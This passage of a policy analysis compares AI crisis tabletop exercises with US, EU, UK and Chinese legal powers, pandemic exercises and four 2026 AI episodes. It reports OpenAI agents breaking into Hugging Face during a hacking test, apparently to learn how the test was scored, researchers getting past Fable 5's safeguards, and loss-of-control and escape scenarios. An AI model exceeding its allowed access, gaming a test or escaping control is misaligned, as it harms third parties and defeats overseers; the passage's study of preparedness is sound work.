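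Another question was about how the government coordinates preparedness across departments for loss of control. The science minister Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered in March by describing research at the AI Security Institute and a funding programme worth up to £27 million, but he named no committee, lead official or plan. One may exist in secret, but he had good reason to mention it when asked directly.

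In an emergency, British ministers could still use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows the government to make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including through the loss of food, power or communications. Because the test depends on the event's effects, ministers would not first have to establish that AI was the cause. As in the United States, the gap in the published documents is more in procedure than in legal powers.

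The Strategist calls China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives a more modest account. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. The details are in guidelines that a national standards committee issued that September. These set out ten categories of incident, four levels of severity and four phases of response, from prevention to recovery.

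These guidelines are for companies providing generative AI services. Zhang and colleagues find that China's measures mostly address harmful content and security problems, and that its preparations for catastrophe remain underdeveloped. A Chinese official would have a severity scale to consult, which the European officials lacked, but it might not help much with AI agents that had taken over factories.

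### Getting information from AI companies

The American players were largely right that their government depends on what companies choose to tell it. The main federal arrangement comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber abilities. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

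The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

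Early access would give officials a head start, but a committee facing rogue agents would also need recent server logs, reports of earlier incidents and the engineers' best guess about what the model will do next. The order does not require companies to provide any of this.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that allows the President to direct private industry for national defence, might help the government get information from AI companies. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that President Biden used Title VII, the Act's information-gathering part, to require AI companies to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump later rescinded that order. Ball and Frazier doubt that Title VII would force a company to hand over a model for testing, because its usual purpose is to obtain testimony and inspect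 books and records. In a crisis, testimony and records would be a large part of what the committee wanted, so players who assumed that the government could only request cooperation may have overlooked this power.

Officials would first have to check that the power was still in force. In February, Rozenshtein wrote that the Act's latest extension would end in September 2026. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) shows that the administration was still directing money under the Act in October, but this does not establish that the Act's compulsory powers were still in force.

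The law that encourages companies to voluntarily share information about cyber threats is also close to lapsing. A stopgap keeps its liability protections in place only until 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want them extended through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Without those protections, a company's lawyers would have another reason to hold back the information CISA requests in its playbook.

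#### Deadlines in days

State laws and the European Union's code of practice do set reporting deadlines. To see how useful they would be, suppose the developer in Robot Insurgency learns on the day of the Los Angeles attack that its model is involved. The committee holds its second meeting seven days later.

| Rule | Longest time allowed | When the report could arrive |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 6 days before the second meeting |
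| EU code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 5 days before |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 4 days before |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 2 days before |
| California SB 53, other critical safety incidents | 15 days | 8 days after |

California's general deadline would be useless to the committee, but its 24-hour rule for threats to life would probably apply and could be very useful. New York's 72-hour deadline would be soon enough for a crisis that develops over a week, but not for one that develops overnight. The state reports go to state or local authorities, so someone would have to forward them to Washington.

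The calculation is generous because it assumes that the developer knows its model is responsible. In the scenario, nobody knew this on the first day, so the developer could not have reported it then. Shorter deadlines would also produce worse reports. A sensible rule might require a two-line warning within hours and a full account within 15 days, so that officials would at least know whom to call.

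#### Brussels has more power than Berlin

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power to demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. The Act set August 2026 for enforcement of these rules to begin. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the code of practice is voluntary, but developers of models with systemic risk that do not sign it must show another way that they meet the Act's binding obligations.

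In the FlowGPT exercises, German, Dutch and French officials complained that they had to rely on assessments that the developer volunteered. This was accurate for national cabinets, but the European Commission now has some of the power they lacked. A German minister would need a fast way to ask the Commission to use it, and a future exercise could usefully include someone playing the Commission.

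A power to demand records is of little use without people who can interpret them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) finds that the US government has too few AI security specialists for a crisis and cannot bring in outsiders fast enough, because its hiring usually takes months. A fairly inexpensive solution would be to keep a list of experts who already have security clearances and have agreed to serve, including some who do not work for the company under investigation.

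### Ordering a shutdown

No American statute clearly authorises an official to order a company to switch off a dangerous AI model, though several older laws might provide part of that authority.

| Existing power | What it might do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Put government orders first, or force a company to accept a contract | Its purpose is to obtain goods and services, not to stop them |
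| Export controls | Bar foreigners from using a model | Using a model on an American server may not count as an export |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block transactions with foreigners | It needs a largely foreign threat and exempts informational materials |
| Communications Act | Close communications facilities | It needs a war or the threat of one |

All of these laws except the Defense Production Act depend on a foreign connection or a threat of war. RAND's players wanted attribution mainly so that they could choose the right response, but it may therefore also determine which responses are legal. The President would have a strong case for using wartime communications powers to close a network if China had launched the attack, but the same order would be much harder to defend in court if the AI agents had escaped from a laboratory in California.

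Title I of the Defense Production Act would be more useful for another request, from RAND's players, who wanted to keep defensive AI running during an attack. Rozenshtein describes the government's right to have its orders for an existing product filled first as well established, so a committee could probably use Title I to get priority access to a company's best model. It is much more doubtful that the committee could use it to force the company to build a new one.

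#### Export controls as an off switch

Export controls are the closest thing the government has used to a shutdown power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. When Commerce sent one to Anthropic in June 2026, the order covered only foreign users, but the company could not reliably identify them, so it withdrew two models for everybody.

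Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible. The controls apply most clearly when somebody transfers a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. But people who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, and export law has not traditionally covered foreign use of software on American servers. In January the House passed a bill to extend the law to such access, which suggests that many members thought the law did not already cover it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also questions whether access to the models counts as an export. According to War on the Rocks, one of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the directive.

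S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls told Congress the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. A single department can therefore act within hours, and RAND's players were perhaps too pessimistic about switching off a model on an American company's servers. But this speed comes from skipping review, which the players in Two Moonshots were also tempted to do.

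The procedure for using this power is clearly inadequate. In August five senators asked what standards justify restricting a model and which legal authorities the administration intends to use, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends published criteria that specify which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a problem must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. The White House may have settled some of this privately, since *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that it has been working with companies on secret safety measures. Companies outside those talks still could not plan around those measures.

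Officials might also use the power to order a shutdown as leverage over companies. In The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, a senior defence official says the government could use export controls against AI companies that do not cooperate. If companies see a shutdown order as a punishment, they will be slower to report problems that might lead to one.

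#### What a new law would add

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, is a good guide to what current law lacks. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. Lieu said the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The bill would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a shutdown or a milder restriction after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Grounds for an order would include a loss of control, or unintended behaviour by an AI system that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or risk a fine of up to $20 million a day. If the Secretary did not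 answer within five days, the request would fail.

The bill also directs the department to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, disable one capability or move its users to a backup. RAND's players wanted similar options when they looked for alternatives to switching everything off. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) likewise argues for gradual steps, such as extra safeguards on the dangerous behaviour while the company fixes it.

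But the Secretary could issue orders only after determining that an incident had occurred. The power would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. The Secretary could adjust these definitions, but many makers of delivery robots would fall outside them as written. An order to a company also could not recall copies of an open-weight model, or agents that had already spread to other people's computers. Somani and colleagues similarly warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Most of what defeated the Robot Insurgency players in turn 2 was therefore a technical problem that Congress cannot solve by granting new legal powers.

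The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it for refusing. That power covers the model's availability in the EU, so it would be most useful against a company such as FlowGPT's developer. In Britain, Narayan said only that the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps. Emergency regulations could probably bind a data centre in Manchester, but most leading models run on servers outside British ministers' legal authority.

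### Coordinating with other states

The players who wanted a back channel were asking for preparation, since no law prevents an American president from calling Beijing about a rogue AI. Executive Order 14409 contains no instructions on working with foreign governments, so it does not provide for this preparation. Conner adds that it was unclear whether the administration's unpublished framework would stop companies from sharing models with other governments. If it did, the UK AI Security Institute might first examine a dangerous model during the crisis.

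The problem is greater for countries that depend on American companies. The Strategist argues that Australia needs practical lines of communication to the United States in particular, because many plausible crises would involve models, computers and companies abroad. It also recommends deciding beforehand who can authorise restricting a model and what would happen to essential services that rely on it.

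Zhang and colleagues find that China's safety framework, the EU code and California's law all recognise loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction as dangers. This shared vocabulary would save time in the first call between two governments, but the caller would still need to know whom to ring and whether the Chinese official who answered had the authority to isolate a data centre.

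### Do other experts report the same gaps?

Besides the statutes, four reports that did not rely on crisis exercises can be compared with what the players found. In one, Somani and colleagues examined loss-of-control emergencies directly. They agree with the European players about missing thresholds and with the American players about the limits of containment. Their study is not a fully independent check, because RAND published it and Henri van Soest worked on both it and the report about the European exercises.

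Egan, Michaels and Withers analysed US policy in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They concluded that voluntary information-sharing already faces hurdles and will probably become inadequate as companies have more to lose from openness. For example, Google promised in 2024 to report publicly on what its systems could do, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing a brief description, and a fuller safety evaluation took more than a month. If AI-enabled attacks broke out during such a delay, the government would have to rely mainly on victims for information about the model.

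Egan and colleagues worry about overregulation and want the United States to keep its lead in AI, which makes their support for the players' complaint somewhat more persuasive. They recommend drafting a plan for mandatory reporting and testing in case voluntary methods fail. They also describe the administration's AI Action Plan as a high-level blueprint that leaves questions about legal authority open. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) goes further, finding that the government has yet to develop robust contingency plans for future systems. It suggests a coordination hub, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, as a single place for the cabinet to ask what was happening.

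Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security*. The respondents named speed of response as the biggest gap in defending against AI threats, and agreed that the government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. Players in the United States and Europe asked for much the same. However, the survey is only evidence of what practitioners believe, and many of them may have formed their views at the same meetings as the players. The Institute for Security and Technology organised both the survey and the 2025 simulation of a loss of control.

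A large sample does not protect a survey against bias if worried people are more likely to respond, although the survey's foreword claims that it does. Most respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Their agreement on testing capacity is easier to trust, because people who work in national security are well placed to know whether their government can test a model without its maker's help.

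The practitioners disagreed about whether anyone would notice a loss of control before it mattered. If no one did, California's 24-hour deadline would start too late, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would have no incident to declare.

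## How exercise findings compare with real crises

Checking laws and plans can confirm that a gap exists, but only a real emergency shows how much it matters. Britain and the United States each ran a large pandemic exercise in the few years before Covid-19, so the players' findings can be compared with what happened. AI has not yet caused an emergency on that scale, but four episodes in 2026 tested some of the abilities that players in AI exercises thought their governments lacked.

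### Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

In October 2016 more than 950 people from government departments, health services, local emergency partnerships and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day British exercise. It simulated the seventh week of an influenza pandemic with 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths, and was built around four mock meetings of the government's crisis committee. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) stresses the exercise's conclusion that Britain's preparations were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals, social care and the services that handle the dead could not expand fast enough. The health service's plan to free beds by moving patients into social care would also have required a lot of extra support there.

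The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion for four days in August 2019, with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, an influenza virus spread from China to Chicago and then across the country, and forecasters expected 586,000 American deaths. According to the department's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), HHS was supposed to lead the response but could not assign work to other departments and had little money to pay them for it. Players were unsure whether disaster-relief law covered a pandemic, or how to use the Defense Production Act to get supplies. The United States also could not make enough masks, needles or medicines, and would have to compete with other countries for imports.

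During play, only three of the twelve states said they were unclear about how the government would distribute vaccines and stockpiled supplies, but at a meeting afterwards nearly all the states agreed that this was a problem. A count taken during play would have made it look like a minority complaint, which is another reason to be careful with counts of how many of RAND's groups raised a point.

Covid-19 confirmed the main findings of both exercises. The Independent reported that Katharine Hammond, former director of the British government's civil emergencies secretariat, agreed at the inquiry that the Cygnus assessment "proved to be correct". In the United States, agencies had to rewrite their pandemic plan in March 2020 to add a White House task force and the option of having FEMA, the disaster agency, lead the response. *Biodefense* (2021), from Congress's auditors at the GAO, notes that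 FEMA went well beyond its planned supporting role and helped manage supply shortages.

### Finding a gap and closing it

Britain had more than three years to act on Cygnus. Ministers discussed pandemic flu in February 2017 but, according to Hallett, nobody at the meeting mentioned the exercise's main conclusion. They asked for a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which was soon short of resources and did not meet for a year from November 2018. The ministerial committee that asked for it never met again. Officials paused some of the work to plan for a no-deal Brexit. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him. The follow-up to an exercise can make a gap harder to notice, because people assume someone else is closing it.

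In June 2020 the government reviewed its progress on the exercise's 22 lessons, in a paper later published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). It found that it had fully addressed eight and partly addressed six, and was still working on the other eight. The review may overstate the number fully addressed. The government marked the lessons on rationing and expanding hospital care as complete because officials had written two internal briefing papers, although the health service was still developing the guidance for its staff.

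Some of the work helped. After Cygnus, officials drafted an emergency powers bill for an influenza pandemic, which became the initial basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. In the first stages of Covid-19, the prison service used plans it had developed with the board. The Brexit planning that displaced much of the other work also improved the government's ability to move staff where it needed them, by the government's own assessment.

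The United States had only five months between its exercise and its first confirmed case of Covid-19, in January 2020. HHS dated its after-action report that same month. HHS and FEMA officials told GAO that they could not fix the problems the exercise had found before they had to respond to the pandemic.

Lack of time can explain why agencies didn't fix the problems Crimson Contagion found, but not why they hadn't fixed those found in the decade before it. GAO counted 74 exercises on biological incidents between 2009 and 2019 that involved more than one federal department or agency. It examined 19 after-action reports from exercises and real incidents, which contained more than 500 findings, and identified long-standing problems with coordination and managing information. The agencies did not routinely review the results together to look for patterns. They evidently had plenty of findings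 already, so assigning a few people to follow up on them would probably have been more useful than running another exercise.

### What both exercises missed

Cygnus began in the seventh week of its pandemic, and Crimson Contagion began at almost the same point, 47 days after the first American case. The virus had already spread widely by then, so players in both exercises could practise coping with it but not stopping it early. Both scenarios also used influenza. Two of the Cygnus lessons still open in June 2020 concerned antiviral drugs for flu, and acting on them would have done little against a coronavirus.

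In February 2016, a smaller British exercise, Exercise Alice, rehearsed an outbreak of the same kind of virus that later caused Covid-19. Players dealt with 50 cases of MERS, a deadly coronavirus, and discussed quarantine, border checks and testing. They produced 12 actions, but the health department never assigned them to anybody. The department also did not finish a paper on how South Korea had handled a real MERS outbreak in 2015, or a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. Hallett finds that nobody in the department or the public health agency considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain might stop a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

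South Korea had built a network of laboratories after an earlier outbreak and could expand testing quickly in 2020. A real outbreak may be more persuasive than an exercise. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a synthesis of RAND's scenarios would be more useful than another set of separate reports, since the next AI crisis could easily combine the scale of one scenario with the cause of another.

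### Four AI episodes in 2026

The table splits the first episode in two, because the government reacted very differently to two of Anthropic's model releases.

| Episode | What officials learned, and from whom | What the government did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, from April | Anthropic told them about its model's hacking abilities | Objected to wider access and later issued a scaled-back order | Days for emergency calls, at least several weeks for the order |
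| Fable 5, June | Amazon's chief executive told them that researchers had got past its safeguards | Ordered export restrictions | Probably a day or two |
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's agents had broken into another company; it is unclear who told officials first | Worked with companies on secret safety measures | A few weeks |
| Outages, November | Several important systems had failed, as the operators could see | Said it had no evidence of an attack | Days or weeks |
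| Cryptography, from summer | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told them of unexpectedly fast progress | Asked for a pause and considered new rules | Months |

#### Mythos and Fable 5

Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before giving the model to a small group of companies in April, so the government did not have to learn about it from an attack. According to Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, one senior official called the news a "red flashing light", and officials held urgent calls around the clock for days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried about the banks, so he and the chair of the Federal Reserve called a meeting with Wall Street executives.

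The government was also fighting Anthropic in court, because the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) describes a 17 April meeting where Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, tried to keep that dispute separate from the rest of the relationship. CP24's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026) adds that Wiles sounded out Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about Mythos.

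The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the White House told Anthropic it opposed giving the model to about 70 more organisations. The White House apparently did not order the company to drop the plan. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), a company spokesperson described "collaborative conversations" with the government about adding more organisations, which suggests that Anthropic considered the matter open to negotiation.

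Officials then disagreed over a draft executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. In May, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, persuaded President Trump to scrap it. Wiles and Bessent were angry and later got Trump to sign a weaker version, apparently the order that set up the voluntary framework for early access.

The government moved much faster in June. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told White House officials on a Friday that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on Fable 5, another Anthropic model. According to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, the President agreed this was dangerous, and his team abruptly imposed export restrictions. Anthropic was already in talks that weekend to get them lifted. It is unclear whether any government expert had reproduced the problem first.

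Amazon took its warning to Bessent, who did not directly oversee AI testing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) quotes a source who explained that companies trusted him. A trusted contact is better than none, but the arrangement depends on one person staying in office and being reachable.

#### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents' main goal seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

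Raw Story reports that the incident deepened officials' fear of AI acting outside human control. White House teams studied threats to power grids and water systems, sometimes with help from the NSA and the CIA, and involved HHS in work on biological weapons. By early August the White House was working with companies on its secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised what they called an "ad-hoc" strategy, according to Tucker. As far as outsiders can tell, the companies cooperated voluntarily. In November, four months after the incident, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its safeguards had been inadequate, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

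#### The November outages

Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) reports that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures, though people wondered whether AI or an attack had caused them.

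AI may still have contributed indirectly. Organisations were rushing to repair security flaws that AI had found, and hurried repairs can break things. The Director of National Intelligence gave this as the reason for the NSA's outage. RAND's players regarded stronger cyberdefences as a no-regret action, but the outage suggests that strengthening them too quickly can cause harm. Governments should still repair the flaws, though they might do it in stages and keep a way to undo each change.

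#### The pause in cryptography research

Since the summer, AI companies had been privately telling the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, about their progress in code-breaking. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had not broken the encryption that protects the internet but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

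The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied. However, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report, based on two unnamed people, that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, Google's had almost stopped in November, and OpenAI had paused too. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said publicly that they had found weaknesses in some encryption but that these posed no immediate threat. Their statement did not announce a pause.

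Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) also reports that the agency was by then considering firmer measures. Researchers might need security clearances, and the NSA might see important findings first.

### How well the games anticipated these episodes

The exercises matched real crises most closely in the government's dependence on AI companies for information. Officials learned about Mythos from its developer, about Fable 5 from another technology company, and about code-breaking from the companies doing the research. Players in Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and the European exercises expected to depend on developers in this way.

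But many players also expected developers to withhold or distort information, whereas these companies volunteered news that could lead to restrictions on their own work. This is encouraging, but officials can't know about warnings they never received. The government also had more expertise than the players assumed, at least on this subject. The NSA has some of the world's best codebreakers, and VandeHei considers it the only federal agency able to test the top models thoroughly. The agency would find it much harder to check a company's claim about a biological virus.

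Attribution mattered far less in the four real episodes than in Robot Insurgency. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a known company, and investigators could form a view of their motives within weeks, whereas RAND's players never learned the motives of the agents in their exercise. Investigators had a better chance in July because the agents were taking part in a company's own test. Agents running on stolen computers might leave fewer records. None of the four episodes was a major attack by an unknown enemy, so they can't be used to judge whether the government could identify one quickly.

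The November outages were more like the exercise in Dalian, where players saw the damage before they knew the cause and there turned out to be no attacker. Scenario writers almost never script such false alarms. Every RAND group that worried about a rogue AI in turn 1 learned in turn 2 that it was right. Real officials will probably face many more weeks like the one in November, and a committee that has only rehearsed real attacks may be too quick to assume it is facing one.

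The European players' difficulty with thresholds seems real. The White House opposed wider access to Mythos, restricted Fable 5 and asked for a pause in cryptography research, but published no rule explaining why each case called for a different response. It may have a private rule. VandeHei reports that the administration has secretly rejected or pulled back several models, and outsiders cannot know whether it did so consistently. A threshold based on lost services would have worked tolerably well in November, because officials would have met when flights were grounded and could have gone home once they found no attack.

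The players' worries about speed were only partly right. In June the government acted within days, faster than many players thought possible, but it took at least several weeks on the executive order and months on cryptography. Officials acted faster when one department could respond alone to a simple warning than when they had to agree on a general policy. The June decision was also the crudest, because it cut off access to the model for every Fable 5 user. This supports the argument in Two Moonshots for a short emergency procedure that still includes a technical review.

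The games largely left out conflict within the government. In May, Wiles and Bessent thought they had a policy, but one adviser persuaded the President to drop it. RAND could easily add such conflict by having the facilitator announce in turn 2 that the President has rejected the committee's advice after talking to someone who was not in the room.

### Judging with hindsight

All these comparisons were made after the fact, which makes the games look better than they should. Most of the 19 items on RAND's Robot Insurgency list are fairly general. If each had a 30 per cent chance of seeming relevant to any given AI incident, an average of five or six would seem to fit each incident by chance. Writing predictions down beforehand would be a fairer test. For example, former players could estimate how many hours the government will need to identify the model behind the next serious attack, and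 the organisers could check the answers later.

The four episodes are also a poor sample. They are the ones that became public, and most of what is known about three of them comes from unnamed officials or other insiders with their own reasons to talk. All four were milder than RAND's scripts. Hallett concludes that the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which was less severe than expected, gave British governments a false sense of security. American officials could make the same mistake if they infer from what companies did in 2026 that voluntary cooperation works. A company that agrees to pause one line of research may refuse a request that would close its main business.

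### Whether exercises change policy

No published account of the four episodes credits an exercise with shaping the government's response. Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) comes closest, describing late-April meetings where officials and companies held "table reads" of possible guidance on using Mythos. Reading a draft aloud with the people who will have to follow it is a good way to find mistakes, but participants did not have to respond to an invented crisis, as they would in a tabletop exercise.

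This is weak evidence that the exercises had no effect. RAND does not name its players, so a deputy secretary could have repeated an argument from Robot Insurgency in the White House without anyone outside knowing. The planning Jake Sullivan described is classified and took place under a different president. CISA's playbook came out of its exercises, but there is no public sign that anyone used it in July.

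The pandemic exercises left clearer traces, mostly documents. Ministers who needed emergency powers in March 2020 had a draft bill to start from. American officials told GAO that they had used lessons from earlier exercises on anthrax and SARS when they revised the national plan for biological incidents in 2017. By contrast, Cygnus's general warning that Britain was unprepared was correct but changed very little. An AI exercise would therefore be more likely to influence policy if its organisers followed it with something an official could use the same day, such as a list of contacts at each company and a draft shutdown order with the legal authority filled in.

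Someone also has to be responsible for the follow-up. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments publish the findings of each pandemic exercise within three months and an action plan within six, and keep the reports and plans in a single online archive, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. RAND published its Robot Insurgency findings within a few months of the last run, which is reasonably quick, but no department has to respond to them. A department that sends officials to an exercise could agree beforehand to reply in writing, naming the person responsible for addressing each gap it accepts and explaining why it rejects the others.
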